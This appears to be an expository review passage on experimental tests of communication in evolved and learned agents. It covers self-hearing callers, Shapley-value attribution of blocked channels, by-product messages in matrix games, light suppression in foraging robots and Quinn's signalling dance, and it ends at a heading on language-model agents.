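Two agents move on a square surface whose opposite edges join up. A grid divides the surface into 16 cells, each with one of two types of cover. Every 150 time steps a predator attacks, and only one type of cover protects against it. One agent, the sentinel, receives a warning that shows which type is safe. The other needs calls to choose its cover reliably. Both agents run copies of the same network, so the network must perform well in both roles. It has five neurons and 83 evolved parameters, and its outputs steer the agent and switch its call on or off. The caller also receives its own call as input, at full strength, one time step later.

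Fitness was 0.9 times the survival rate in the worst of 20 trials plus 0.1 times the average across all 20, so a perfect score required both agents to survive every attack in every trial. About 5 per cent of more than 2,000 evolutionary runs produced such agents, 112 in all.

Nunley sorted the agents into types by testing each one alone. He held its inputs fixed for 100 steps and recorded how it called and moved on safe cover, on unsafe cover and with no predator present, first with self-hearing and then without. The largest group, 44 safety callers, call once they are on safe cover, and the partner uses the call to find its own cover. Another 25, the alarm indicators, call whenever a predator is present and do not need to hear themselves to do so. The 22 self-regulatory callers also call when a predator is present, but their behaviour changes markedly when they cannot hear their own call.

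The remaining 21 agents fit none of these groups. Twelve of them showed no steady difference in calling between the conditions, and eight of those twelve also did not react to a sudden change of cover. All the same, the twelve survived less often in the full task when Nunley removed all communication. Tests on single agents would not have shown that their calls mattered.

He then put all 112 through the full task in pairs, under four conditions and with 20 random seeds for each:

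| Mean fitness | Both heard | Own calls removed | Partner's calls removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety callers | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Alarm indicators | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Self-regulatory callers | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Removing the partner's calls lowers fitness to about 0.58 in every group, because the agent without a warning then cannot learn which cover is safe. Removing an agent's own calls, by contrast, lowers fitness by a tenth in safety callers and by more than half in self-regulatory callers.

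### How a call can sustain its caller's escape

When a self-regulatory caller receives the warning, it begins to call. One step later it hears its own call, which helps keep the network in the state that drives the escape. This input lasts as long as the agent keeps calling. Without this input, the agent can no longer move differently on safe and unsafe cover, so it fails to stay on safe cover and leave unsafe cover. A safety caller doesn't need to hear itself, since it has already escaped by the time it calls. In alarm indicators, the connections among the neurons keep the escape going without outside input.

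Nunley suggests that the call may act as an external memory for a network too small to hold the necessary state. If so, the call must store more than the warning. The warning stayed on for all 100 steps in the single-agent tests, so agents that failed there had not forgotten it.

The timing of calls fits this account. Of the 47 agents that call during a threat, 22 depend on self-hearing, compared with 5 of the 49 that call from safety (p < 0.0001). A call can help control an escape only if the agent makes it during the escape.

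Removing self-hearing therefore breaks part of the agent's control loop. The agent loses no information from its partner, because its own call contains only what its own network has just produced. (A signal is usually defined by its effect on receivers, and here the caller is one of them.) But the block can also affect the partner, since a sentinel that cannot hear itself may call differently and guide its partner less well. The 0.40 may thus combine the caller's failure to escape with its partner's. To separate them, one could remove self-hearing from the sentinel alone and score the two agents' survival separately. One could also replace the agent's own call with a constant 1 during each threat. If the agent could then escape again, its network would need only a steady input, like the robots of pair B.

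Muting the senders would block both channels at once, so the experimenter would see only the last column of the table. Self-regulatory callers lose 0.77 when muted but 0.42 when only the partner's calls are blocked, so treating the whole 0.77 as the value of what they tell each other would overstate it. The same mistake would matter little for safety callers, because muting them gives 0.55 and blocking the partner's calls gives 0.58, although only an equivalence test could show that the difference is negligible.

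Aharonov-Barki and colleagues took care to avoid a similar confusion. To find out whether a network's output neurons also took part in its internal computation, they disconnected those neurons from the rest of the network instead of knocking them out. Some of the evolved foraging agents relied on feedback from their motor neurons as a memory. An agent with a position sensor did not need this feedback, and its motor neurons had contributions near zero.

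Self-hearing also predates Nunley's work, though Nunley describes it as absent from earlier minimal models of evolved communication. In *Behavioural coordination structural congruence and entrainment* (2000), Di Paolo evolved pairs of agents that had to find each other by sound and stay close together, and each heard its own sound as well as its partner's. Perturbing the agents showed that signalling had also become part of the sender's own movement. Nunley adds a comparison of separate blocks across more than a hundred independently evolved controllers.

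In two other robot studies, the way a robot hears its own signal affects what blocking can test. In *Operational Aspects of the Evolved Signalling Behaviour* (Tuci, Ampatzis and colleagues, 2006), a robot's own sound and the sounds of other robots add up in the same microphones, whose reading cannot exceed 1. A robot that emits at full volume therefore saturates its microphones and cannot hear the others. Removing its own sound from the input would break any feedback loop but would also let it hear the other robots, so the two effects could cancel. Marocco and Nolfi's robots receive their own last signal through a separate input, which would make it easy to block that signal without affecting what they hear from others. But the test silenced only the other robots' signals, so it could not show whether the robots used their own.

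### Dividing a loss between channels

When channels interact, the losses from blocking each one alone do not add up to the loss from blocking them all together. Blocking self-regulatory callers' own calls lowers their fitness by 0.60, and blocking their partner's calls lowers it by 0.42. The sum is 1.02, which is more than their total fitness.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members, gives shares that do add up. Imagine blocking the channels one after another until none is left. The fall in performance when a given channel goes depends on which others have gone before it. A channel's Shapley value is its average fall over all possible orders. For n channels, with F(S) the performance when only the channels in the set S are open, it is

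φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [F(S with i) − F(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain channel i, and |S| is the number of channels in S. The factor with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the channels in S are still open after i has gone.

Two channels have only two orders, each with a weight of one half. For self-regulatory callers,

φ(self-hearing) = ½ [(1.00 − 0.40) + (0.58 − 0.23)] = 0.475

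φ(partner-hearing) = ½ [(1.00 − 0.58) + (0.40 − 0.23)] = 0.295,

and the two add up to the total loss of 0.77. The same calculation for each group gives:

| | Safety callers | Alarm indicators | Self-regulatory callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without own calls | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Loss without partner's calls | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Loss without both | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Interaction | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
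| Share of self-hearing | 0.065 | 0.23 | 0.475 |
| Share of partner-hearing | 0.385 | 0.38 | 0.295 |

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* explains Shapley values with the example of people who share an office and its energy bill. An equal split would be unfair, because the heaviest user should pay most and someone who used nothing should pay nothing. Shapley values add up to the total, give nothing to a channel that never makes a difference, and give equal shares to interchangeable channels. If two scores are added together, each channel's share of the sum is the sum of its two shares. No other rule has all four properties, as *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) points out in applying the method to deep networks. Because of the last property, shares computed from a group's mean scores equal the mean of its members' individual shares.

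Applying Shapley values to lesion data grew out of work on evolved agents. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) chose contribution values by how well they predicted performance after several simultaneous lesions. For the controllers of evolved agents, these values predicted performance significantly better than single lesions did. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) then introduced the Shapley value in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. Kaufman and colleagues prefer it to methods that minimise prediction error because its axioms allow only one answer.

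Shapley values need a score for every combination, so the number of tests again becomes a problem. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which a laser had destroyed up to eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Only 31 of the 256 combinations had measured scores, so they used a statistical model to predict the rest. The model explained 65 to 80 per cent of the variation in scores that had not been used to fit it. They argue that the resulting Shapley values are more accurate than the individual predictions because errors tend to cancel when averaged, provided that the model has no systematic bias. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced less demanding variants and tested them on the controllers of foraging agents with up to 100 neurons.

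One can also average over a random sample of orders. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) compared sampled values with exact ones for predators that had learned by reinforcement to chase prey together, and found the two close. The shares there were for whole agents instead of channels, but the calculation is the same.

### What an averaged share hides

All three pairs of robots in the example with the doors have the same Shapley values, 0.2 for the lamp and 0.2 for the buzzer. Yet removing the lamp would cost the redundant pair nothing, the pair that needs both channels 0.4, and the remaining pair 0.2. With two channels, a share always equals the single loss minus half the interaction:

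φᵢ = (loss when only channel i is blocked) − I/2.

The Shapley value thus splits the interaction evenly among the channels, so the shares alone don't show it. An engineer needs the single loss to tell whether a robot can do without its lamp, and the joint loss to tell how much communication contributes overall. The shares give neither loss, so a report should always list the scores for the separate conditions beside them.

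A channel's share can easily mislead. In Nunley's intact agents, losing the partner's calls lowers fitness by 0.42 in both safety callers and self-regulatory callers. Yet partner-hearing has a share of 0.385 in safety callers and only 0.295 in self-regulatory callers, which could be misread as a sign that self-regulatory callers make less use of their partners. The shares differ only because of the condition in which the agents have already lost self-hearing, where the partner's calls add 0.35 to the fitness of safety callers and 0.17 to that of self-regulatory callers. The second gain is presumably smaller because an agent that cannot sustain an escape has little use for knowing where to go.

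Averaging can also hide a channel's effect, because a channel that helps on its own but hinders alongside others could have a share near zero and look unused. In the worms, one pair of sensory neurons, called ASH, had a negative share, so on average the animals reached an attractant more successfully without it. For three of the four attractants, ASH and the most important pair, ASE, each contributed less when the other was intact.

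### How far the self-hearing result extends

Nunley's agents have a single input that adds the two calls together, so a reading of 1 may come from either agent. When both are calling, the reading is 2, and blocking either call lowers it to 1, so the two blocks have the same effect on the input. Self-regulatory callers often call together, and the gap between 0.40 and 0.58 must therefore arise when only one of them is calling. Agents with a separate input for each sound could evolve to treat the sounds differently, and might show a different pattern of losses.

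The groups are separated by thresholds. An agent counted as dependent on self-hearing if removing it changed the total amount of calling by more than 1.0, or if it brought the difference between movement on unsafe and safe cover below 1.0. Alarm indicators counted as independent under this rule, yet they lose 0.27 in the full task. Nunley treats dependence as a matter of degree and reports that the groups stay in the same order when the thresholds change. The low score of self-regulatory callers is less surprising than it looks, because he defined that group by its reaction to the same block. The new finding is that an effect seen in isolated agents also occurs in pairs under attack.

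The result is narrower still because the group sizes describe only networks with perfect scores. A network with only five neurons benefits greatly from keeping part of its state outside itself, but larger networks may not need to. Every pair also consisted of identical copies, so the result doesn't show how these callers would perform with a partner that calls differently.

All the runs had self-hearing switched on, so the losses show how much the evolved agents depend on it, not whether they do better than agents that evolve without it. Safety callers keep 0.90 of their fitness when they can't hear themselves, which suggests that agents could evolve to do this task well without ever hearing themselves. Only new runs without self-hearing could show this.

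## Telling a signal from a by-product or noise

Blocking a channel can show that agents depend on a signal, but not why the sender produces it. A robot might switch on its lamp over food because the light brings its partner, or because one neuron happens to drive both the lamp and the brakes. In either case, the partner could learn to follow the light, and blocking it would then lower performance. Much of the vocabulary comes from biologists, who face the same problem with animals.

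### Signals, cues and by-products

Stegmann (2013), in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*, quotes the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper, who define a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved. Scott-Phillips, in *The evolution of communication*, uses the same idea to distinguish signals from cues and coercion. An action is a cue if only the reaction evolved for the exchange, and coercion if only the action did. In artificial agents, it is also common for neither to have evolved for the exchange, in which case the action is a by-product.

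| | Response evolved to be affected by the behaviour | Response did not |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour evolved to affect receivers | Signal | Coercion |
| Behaviour has another origin | Cue | By-product |

Smit (2016) gives examples in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*. A predator's height is a cue, because animals may react to it although the predator did not grow tall to influence them. A push is coercion, because it moves another animal that has not evolved to respond to pushes. Cues can also turn into signals, a process biologists call ritualization. A dog has to bare its teeth before it bites, so other dogs could use the sight of teeth to anticipate an attack. Once they did, selection could favour dogs that bared their teeth as a threat.

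The same behaviour can be a signal in one respect and a cue in another. Stegmann's example is the Pacific rattlesnake, whose rattle probably evolved to warn off predators. The rattle clicks faster when the snake is warmer, and California ground squirrels are more vigilant when they hear a warm snake because warm snakes are more agile. The rattle is therefore a signal, but its click rate is a cue to temperature. With robots too, the verdict should apply to a particular feature, such as a call's timing or strength, not to everything that travels along a channel.

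Researchers use "signal" and "by-product" in different ways. *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals* describes a cue's signalling role as a by-product, whereas here a by-product is information that no receiver has to use. Carazo and Font, in *Putting information back into biological communication*, criticise the lack of an agreed definition, and some biologists define signals by the information they convey instead of by their effects. A definition based on effects is more practical for experiments, because an experimenter can change the effect a message has on receivers and see whether senders still evolve to produce it.

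Signals in this sense are goal-directed only in that their effect on receivers explains why the sender produces them, so the sender need not intend anything. A firefly's flash is a signal, and the light from a lamp controlled by five artificial neurons could be one too. For artificial agents, fitness or reward replaces reproductive success in the definition. A message is a signal if the sender came to produce it because receivers' reactions raised the sender's fitness or reward, and receivers came to react because reacting raised theirs.

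### Messages that predict actions for no reason

The clearest example of a by-product in artificial agents comes from the matrix games of Lowe and colleagues. In each round, two agents see a table of the rewards each will get for every combination of their actions. One agent, picked at random, sends a symbol, the other replies with a symbol, and then both act at once. The games had two, four or eight actions per agent, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols respectively. The agents' interests only partly overlapped. Each pair learned by reinforcement over 250,000 rounds, and most results are averages over ten training runs.

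When every round used the same table, the agents did not learn to communicate. Each settled on one action or, in games of pure conflict, kept cycling through its actions. The researchers then drew a new random table for every round. This made each agent's next action harder for its partner to predict, which gave the agents more reason to announce their actions.

They measured the link between an agent's message m and its own next action a by speaker consistency:

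SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

where p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sends m and then does a. This quantity, known as mutual information, is the amount by which the message reduces uncertainty about the action. It is zero if the two are independent. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and with two actions it cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats.

With random tables and two actions, speaker consistency reached 0.202, compared with 0.001 for randomly generated messages. Other common measures showed that the agents favoured some symbols over others and that particular symbols went with particular actions. In plots of the policies, one agent clearly seemed to announce its next move. Many papers would have concluded from these results that communication had emerged.

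Lowe and colleagues trained new agents under three altered conditions. In one, each agent received random symbols in place of the real messages throughout training, so no message could affect any agent. In another, the weights of the message output kept their random starting values. In the third, each agent had separate networks for messages and actions.

| Training | SC, 2 actions | SC, 4 actions | SC, 8 actions | Reward, 2 actions | Reward, 4 actions | Reward, 8 actions |
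|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.12 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Message output untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.12 |

Scrambling the messages left speaker consistency practically unchanged, so their effect on receivers cannot explain it. Separating the networks nearly eliminated speaker consistency, which suggests that it came from the agents' design. Reward hardly changed in any condition.

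In the normal design, an agent's table and messages pass through two shared layers of units, and the last of these feeds both the action output and the message output. To choose well, the agent has to learn shared layers that separate situations calling for one action from those calling for another. The message output reads the same units, so it picks up this separation even if nobody trains it. Suppose the last shared layer boils down to one number h, which is +1 when the agent is about to choose action A and −1 when it is about to choose B. An untrained message output multiplies h by some random weight, say 0.8, and sends symbol 1 with probability

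1 / (1 + e^(−0.8h)).

The probability of sending the first of two messages is 0.69 before action A and 0.31 before action B. If the agent chooses both actions equally often, speaker consistency is 0.074 nats. Any nonzero weight links the message to the action, and a larger weight strengthens the link.

With separate networks, the link nearly disappears for two and eight actions. With four actions, 0.124 remains, about a quarter of the normal value and far above the 0.008 for random messages, so Lowe and colleagues' claim that the link disappears completely is too strong. Separate networks still see the same table, which can make their outputs correlate. The main result doesn't depend on that claim, because the scrambled runs alone rule out the messages' usefulness as an explanation for the link.

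Receivers ignored messages that did predict their partner's behaviour. To find out why, the researchers trained further networks to predict an agent's action from what its partner could see. Leaving out the messages did not significantly reduce the networks' accuracy. Both agents see the whole table of rewards, and the receiver can learn about as much from it as from the message, so it would have gained almost nothing by attending to the messages.

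The same pattern appeared when agents played repeatedly, remembered the last five rounds and learned by a different algorithm. With two actions, speaker consistency was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks for messages and actions. Lowe and colleagues expect links between messages and actions can arise wherever the two share layers, a common design, but they do not claim that this happens often.

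### Measuring whether receivers respond

Speaker consistency concerns only the sender. Instantaneous coordination applies the same formula to one agent's message and the other agent's next action, also using counts from many rounds. Lowe and colleagues propose a third measure, the causal influence of communication, which they compute separately for each round. They hold everything else the receiver sees fixed, substitute each possible message, and read the probabilities of the receiver's actions from its policy. They then apply the formula, weighting each message by how likely the sender was to send it, and average the results over rounds.

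Suppose a receiver chooses action A with probability 0.9 after message 1 and 0.1 after message 2, and the sender is equally likely to send either. Each action then has an overall probability of 0.5. Two of the four combinations of message and action have probability 0.45 and two have 0.05, so the causal influence is

2 × 0.45 log (0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 log (0.05 / 0.25) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats,

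just over half of the maximum of 0.693.

Instantaneous coordination can miss this influence altogether. If the rewards are reversed in half of the rounds, the best reply to message 1 is A in one kind of round and B in the other. The receiver still follows the messages as closely as before, with an influence of 0.368 in every round. But when the experimenter pools the rounds, the receiver chooses A half the time after each message, so instantaneous coordination is zero.

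Instantaneous coordination can be positive even when receivers ignore every message, for example because both agents respond to the same table, yet Lowe and colleagues list it as sufficient evidence of positive listening. The same objection applies to *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which measures positive listening by how well a classifier can predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, describes a version of instantaneous coordination that links one agent's action, not its message, to the other's next action. This version can detect coordination that bypasses the channel, but it still measures only an association.

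Lowe and colleagues report average causal influence values of 1.408, 1.797 and 2.303 for games with two, four and eight actions. These indicate little or no influence, because the paper gives minimum values of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, the natural logarithms of the numbers of available messages (4, 6 and 10). A reader who assumed that zero meant no influence would think the averages were very large. The algorithm printed in the same paper does have a minimum of zero, because when a message makes no difference, p(a, m) equals p(a) p(m) and every term contains log 1.

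The algorithm computes p(a) by summing p(a, m) over the messages, and mistakenly averaging instead would produce exactly this shift. It would make p(a) too small by a factor equal to the number of messages, which would add the logarithm of that number to every result. If this happened, subtracting the minimum gives the true influence, which is 0.022 nats with two actions, 0.005 with four and less than 0.001 with eight. Whatever caused the shift, only a result's distance from the minimum is meaningful.

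The paper also reports that influence was within 2 per cent of the minimum in 89.3, 97.9 and 99.9 per cent of games for the three sizes. With two actions, 2 per cent of the minimum is 0.028 nats, which allows the probability of an action to vary between 0.39 and 0.61 depending on the message. A few of these games may therefore involve a real reaction, but rewards were still no higher than with scrambled messages.

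Causal influence measures only the effect on the receiver's next action, so it misses messages that the receiver remembers and uses later. It also depends on how often the sender uses each message. The sender of pair B always emits 1, so its messages have zero causal influence, even though the receiver would stop if it got a 0. Trying every message takes a lot of computation when messages contain many symbols. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling messages from the sender's policy and following the agents for longer.

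Inspecting the receiver's weights is a quicker check. If all the weights from the message input are zero, the messages cannot affect the receiver's actions. But large weights do not prove that the messages have an effect. In the matrix games, the message weights were about as large as those from the table of rewards, although the messages had almost no effect.

Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, tighten the definition of positive listening. A receiver listens with sensitivity s if its response to the message it got differs from its response to at least s other messages. A receiver that merely distinguishes silence from sound may have a sensitivity of 1, while one that treats ten symbols in ten ways has a sensitivity of 9. They refine positive signalling too. A message signals a particular set W of the sender's past observations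 and actions if it still depends on W once everything else the sender has observed and done is known:

P(m | V) ≠ P(m | V without W),

where V is the sender's whole history. Suppose a robot's lamp brightens whenever the robot slows down, and the robot slows down on food. The lamp correlates with food, but if food adds nothing once the robot's speed is known, the lamp signals speed.

None of these measures shows whether a response makes sense given the message. If the experimenter knows what the messages mean, sending one by hand and watching the response can help check this. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned a small human-made language for hunting prey. The researchers then put them in an empty arena and inserted words such as "north" by hand. The agents were more likely to move in the named direction than when they received no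 message.

### How much of a link is noise

Messages are noise if they have no link to anything the sender observes or does. Deciding this takes some care, because mutual information estimated from a finite sample is almost always above zero. For independent messages and actions, the average estimate from N rounds is about

(number of actions − 1)(number of messages − 1) / 2N.

With 1,000 rounds, the formula gives 0.0015 nats for two actions and four messages, and 0.0075 for four actions and six messages. Lowe and colleagues found 0.001 and 0.008 for random messages. For the largest games, the formula gives 0.032, twice the 0.016 they found, perhaps because the agents rarely chose some of their eight actions.

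Shuffling gives a more reliable baseline than a formula. The experimenter pairs each set of actions with messages from a different episode, recomputes the measure, repeats this many times, and checks whether the real value stands out from the shuffled values. Successive messages in an episode often resemble each other, so the shuffle should keep each episode's messages together. Shuffling single messages would make the baseline too low, and ordinary repetition could then look like communication. *When Numbers Start Talking*, which studies numbers exchanged between language models, reassigns entire streams of messages between runs and leaves the order within each stream intact.

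### Robots that learned to hide their light

A receiver can use information that nobody sends on purpose. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) evolved 20 independent populations of simulated robots for 500 generations. The robots foraged in groups of ten in an arena three metres square, which contained a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and the robots could tell them apart only from very close by. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also emit blue light, which the others saw with their cameras.

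In one experiment the robots had no control over their blue lights, which came on at random half of the time. The light still became informative, because the robots evolved to find food and stay there, so more of them were lit near it. From the third generation on, blue light was significantly more intense near the food than elsewhere. After the ninth, robots were significantly attracted to blue light. The researchers tested this by placing each robot near a stationary, lit one and recording whether it approached or moved away.

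The light was a cue rather than a signal, because its emission could not evolve. The receivers' response to it evolved, but the senders' behaviour did not evolve to produce that response. An experimenter who knew only the finished robots might have found positive listening and a drop in performance when the light was blocked, and wrongly concluded that the robots were signalling the location of food to one another.

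In another experiment, evolution could also shape when robots lit up. Emitting light did not itself reduce a robot's fitness, but attracting others did, because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once and robots sometimes pushed each other away. The researchers measured information on a scale from 0, where the direction of the light is unrelated to the direction of the food, to 1, where it predicts the direction of the food exactly. Information rose to 0.12 by generation 16, then fell sharply as robots stopped lighting up near the food. After generation 52, they were less likely to emit light there than near the poison. Selection was acting on the light because of its effect on receivers, and it favoured robots that stayed dark near the food.

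By the end, robots still emitted light near food about 12 per cent of the time, and other robots were still slightly attracted to the light. Mitri and colleagues explain this incomplete suppression by the way robots respond less to the light as it becomes less informative. A robot then loses less by emitting light near food, so selection against doing so weakens and mutations keep reintroducing the behaviour. In support of this explanation, selection against emitting light near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to light, although this correlation was significant in only 11 of the 20 populations.

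They tested the effect of mutation by making it 100 times rarer from generation 250 onwards. Light near food fell by a third, but the information in it did not fall detectably. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better and crowded more densely around the food, which made up for the dimmer lights. A sender's behaviour therefore may not reveal the information available to receivers. Each robot lit up less near food than near poison, yet the combined light of a crowd still pointed towards the food. An experimenter who measured only the link between each robot's lamp and its own position would have wrongly concluded that light pointed away from food.

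The robots also varied greatly. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never lit up near food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. About a third were repelled by blue light. Conclusions about signalling drawn from a single robot would therefore depend heavily on which robot was tested.

### A dance without a channel

The lamp in these experiments is a separate piece of equipment, whereas the simulated robots in Quinn's (2001) *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* had only two wheels and a ring of proximity sensors with a range of five centimetres. Each pair had to move 25 centimetres together within ten seconds without colliding or moving out of sensor range. Neither robot could sense which way the other was facing, and one had to lead while the other followed. The controllers evolved for 2,000 generations, and 27 of 30 runs succeeded.

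In one successful run that Quinn describes, both robots begin by turning anticlockwise. The one that first lines up with its partner moves in close and waits, rocking backwards and forwards. When the other lines up, it reverses and the first follows. The robot that approaches becomes the follower, and the one that notices the approach while still turning becomes the leader. When they line up at almost the same time, they divide the roles in a more complicated way.

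Blocking this signal cleanly would be difficult. The robots use the same sensors to detect a partner's approach, avoid collisions and stay together, so masking them would disable much more than communication. Quinn instead removed the parts of the evolved network that did nothing and traced how the rest worked. If the sensor in front of the left wheel stays at or near its maximum for three time steps, the robot reverses. If a sensor nearer the front responds before then, the robot drives forwards. Holding a dummy partner at various distances from a turning robot would be a useful further test. If Quinn's analysis is right, only a very close dummy should make the robot reverse.

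The run also shows how the behaviour evolved. Early robots drove in a straight line. Between generations 50 and 100 they evolved ways of avoiding collisions, but robots that met head-on often got stuck, edging back and forth. By generation 110 some robots reversed after a long spell of close contact, which broke the deadlock because the partner resumed driving forwards. Later robots evolved behaviour that made reversing more likely, and the approach that now triggers it developed from driving and collision avoidance.

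Arranz, Noble and Silverman, in *The origins of communication revisited*, repeated the experiment with different sensors and a set of evolved if-then rules in place of the neural network. Very similar dances evolved, so the result does not depend on the details of Quinn's robots. But they came to doubt that the dance was communication. Two people can coordinate without signalling if one drives round the block until the other appears, and the other comes out on seeing the car. If the driver starts honking three times to announce the car, the honk is a signal. Arranz and colleagues wanted evidence of a similar change in the dance, in which selection exaggerates a movement because of the information it gives the partner.

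In Arranz and colleagues' runs, the robots found the dance and then hardly changed it. The researchers tried to get the robots to exaggerate it by adding noise to the sensors and giving the robots one or two bits of memory. They ran 18 sets of 30 runs, including the original set without noise or memory. Noise lowered performance and memory raised it. In some runs with memory, robots began to rock two steps each way instead of one, but this was not a general trend, and those runs were not among the most successful. Arranz and colleagues call the dance a borderline case at best.

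Exaggeration is good evidence that selection has acted on a movement's effect, but it may be too strict a requirement. It is not part of the definition of a signal, and a partner two centimetres away may already be hard to overlook. A better reason to doubt that the rocking is a signal is that, in Quinn's network, it comes from alternating between driving forwards and avoiding a collision, so it might evolve even if no partner ever responded to it. One could check by evolving pairs whose roles the experimenter assigns at random at the start of each trial, so that a robot has nothing to learn from its partner's approach. If the same approach and rocking still evolved, communication would not be needed to explain them.

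Signals have similar origins in other simulations. In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) placed agents on a grid with scattered food. Four evolvable numbers governed whether an agent moved, whether it headed for lights, whether it used its own light and whether it did so on food. Communication never emerged in 500 runs that began with all four at zero, although it would have helped. It could emerge when agents already approached lights or already lit up on food. It was more likely when they already lit up, because the behaviour still to evolve was movement, which helps an agent find food by chance even without communication. When the researchers cancelled out this extra benefit, the difference disappeared.

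Researchers can use a record of every generation to tell whether the sender's behavior or the receiver's response evolved first. In the experiment by Bernard and colleagues, receivers began to outperform agents without communication an average of 1.4 generations after the timing of the senders' return to the nest first varied with the location of the food. Communication by signal strength, which required the sender's behavior and the receiver's response to evolve together, took 42 times as many generations. They conclude that return times began as a cue and became a signal. Return times must have been only a cue for a short time, because the sender's fitness depended entirely on how long the receiver spent on the food. Once receivers used the timing, selection could preserve it only through its effect on them.

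### Tests of why senders signal

Removing the audience is the easiest test to run on finished agents. Smit notes that the alarm calls of vervet monkeys depend on the social context, which suggests that the calls are more than an outburst of fear. With robots, the experimenter could disconnect the partner's signal input and compare how much the sender signals, leaving the partner in place because removing it would also change what the sender sees and where it can move. A fall in signalling would suggest that the sender adjusts to its listeners. No change would be little evidence either way, since many evolved robots cannot detect whether anyone is listening, and their signals may still have evolved because listeners were usually present.

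An experimenter can also test a signal's function by evolving agents in conditions where receivers don't need the information. The signal should then fade, as it did in Montes-Gonzalez's robots with a compass. But that result came from a single run, and the test needs many runs in which receivers need the information and many in which they don't. Adding a small penalty for signalling in both groups also helps, because a useless signal should then vanish unless the sender cannot avoid it. Mitri and colleagues give the example of a small rodent that cannot cross the forest floor without rustling, even though the noise helps owls.

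Changing what senders gain from being heard is a more direct test of whether they signal because of the effect on receivers. If so, they should signal less when that effect hurts them. The robots' suppression of light near food fits this prediction. In earlier experiments by Floreano and colleagues, robots used the same equipment to cooperate or deceive, depending on relatedness and the level of selection. Blythe and Scott-Phillips removed the conflict by making each light visible only to agents of the same type, so that hiding or misleading brought no benefit. These studies differ in too many other ways to compare directly. A cleaner experiment would use the same arena and kind of robot throughout and vary only how many can feed at once. If robots suppress their lights because of crowding, they should do so less when there is room for all of them to feed.

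Retraining with a scrambled channel is the most general of these tests, because the experimenter doesn't have to know what a message means or whom it benefits. If messages are still linked to the sender's situation after retraining, the link must have a cause other than communication. The experimenter has to scramble the channel throughout training and for every receiver, including the sender. If only the partner's input is scrambled, an agent that uses its own calls to regulate its behavior will keep calling, and the experimenter could mistake those calls for a by-product.

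The choice of replacement messages can also affect the result. In the matrix games, random symbols kept the receivers' inputs within the usual range, and no penalty or crowding depended on the messages. In an arena, scrambled signals may send robots to the wrong places, which would give senders different experiences than in normal runs. A weaker link could reflect those experiences rather than the fact that receivers no longer get the senders' real signals. Fixing the signal input at a constant in another group of runs would show how large this effect is.

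Scrambled training can also show that a message is part signal and part by-product. Suppose the link between the message and the sender's situation is 0.5 nats in normal runs and 0.2 in scrambled ones. Part of the link evidently arises even when the receiver can't use the message, but the remaining 0.3 nats is not a reliable measure of signalling, because the two causes may interact. It is better to test features of the message separately, such as timing, strength and choice of symbol, to see which lose their link to the sender's situation under scrambling.

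### From results to verdicts

The verdicts below assume several independent runs in each condition. "Link" is short for positive signalling and "response" for positive listening.

| What the tests find | Verdict | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| No more of a link than shuffled messages have | Noise, although receivers may still need a steady input | Random messages in the matrix games |
| A link, practically no response, and the same link after scrambled training | By-product | Normal messages in the matrix games |
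| A link and a response, but senders that cannot control what they emit | Cue | Robots with random lights |
| A link and a response, with less emission where being heard hurts the sender | Cue that selection is suppressing | Robots whose lights could evolve |
| A link and a response, and no link after scrambled training | Signal | Timing of the return to the nest, though without scrambled training |
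| A link that survives scrambling of the partner's input but not of the sender's own | Signal that the sender uses itself | Self-regulatory callers, if the test were run |
| A link and a response, but no evidence about how they arose | Undecided between signal, cue and coercion | The EASA safe pair |
| A link but no response, and no link after scrambled training | Undecided: receivers may have stopped using a former signal, or may respond only in situations not tested | None here |
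| A weaker link after scrambled training | Undecided until each feature has its own test | None here |
| Movements that help the partner but also have another use | Undecided until new runs remove the partner's need for them | Quinn's dance |
| Signalling that dies out in a single run without a need for it | Undecided until more runs agree | Robots with a compass |

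## Testing channels between language-model agents

Language-model agents usually communicate in text, which people can read, but some recent systems send numbers from a model's internal computations. People can't read these messages directly, so blocking tests are useful here too.

### What the agents pass instead of text

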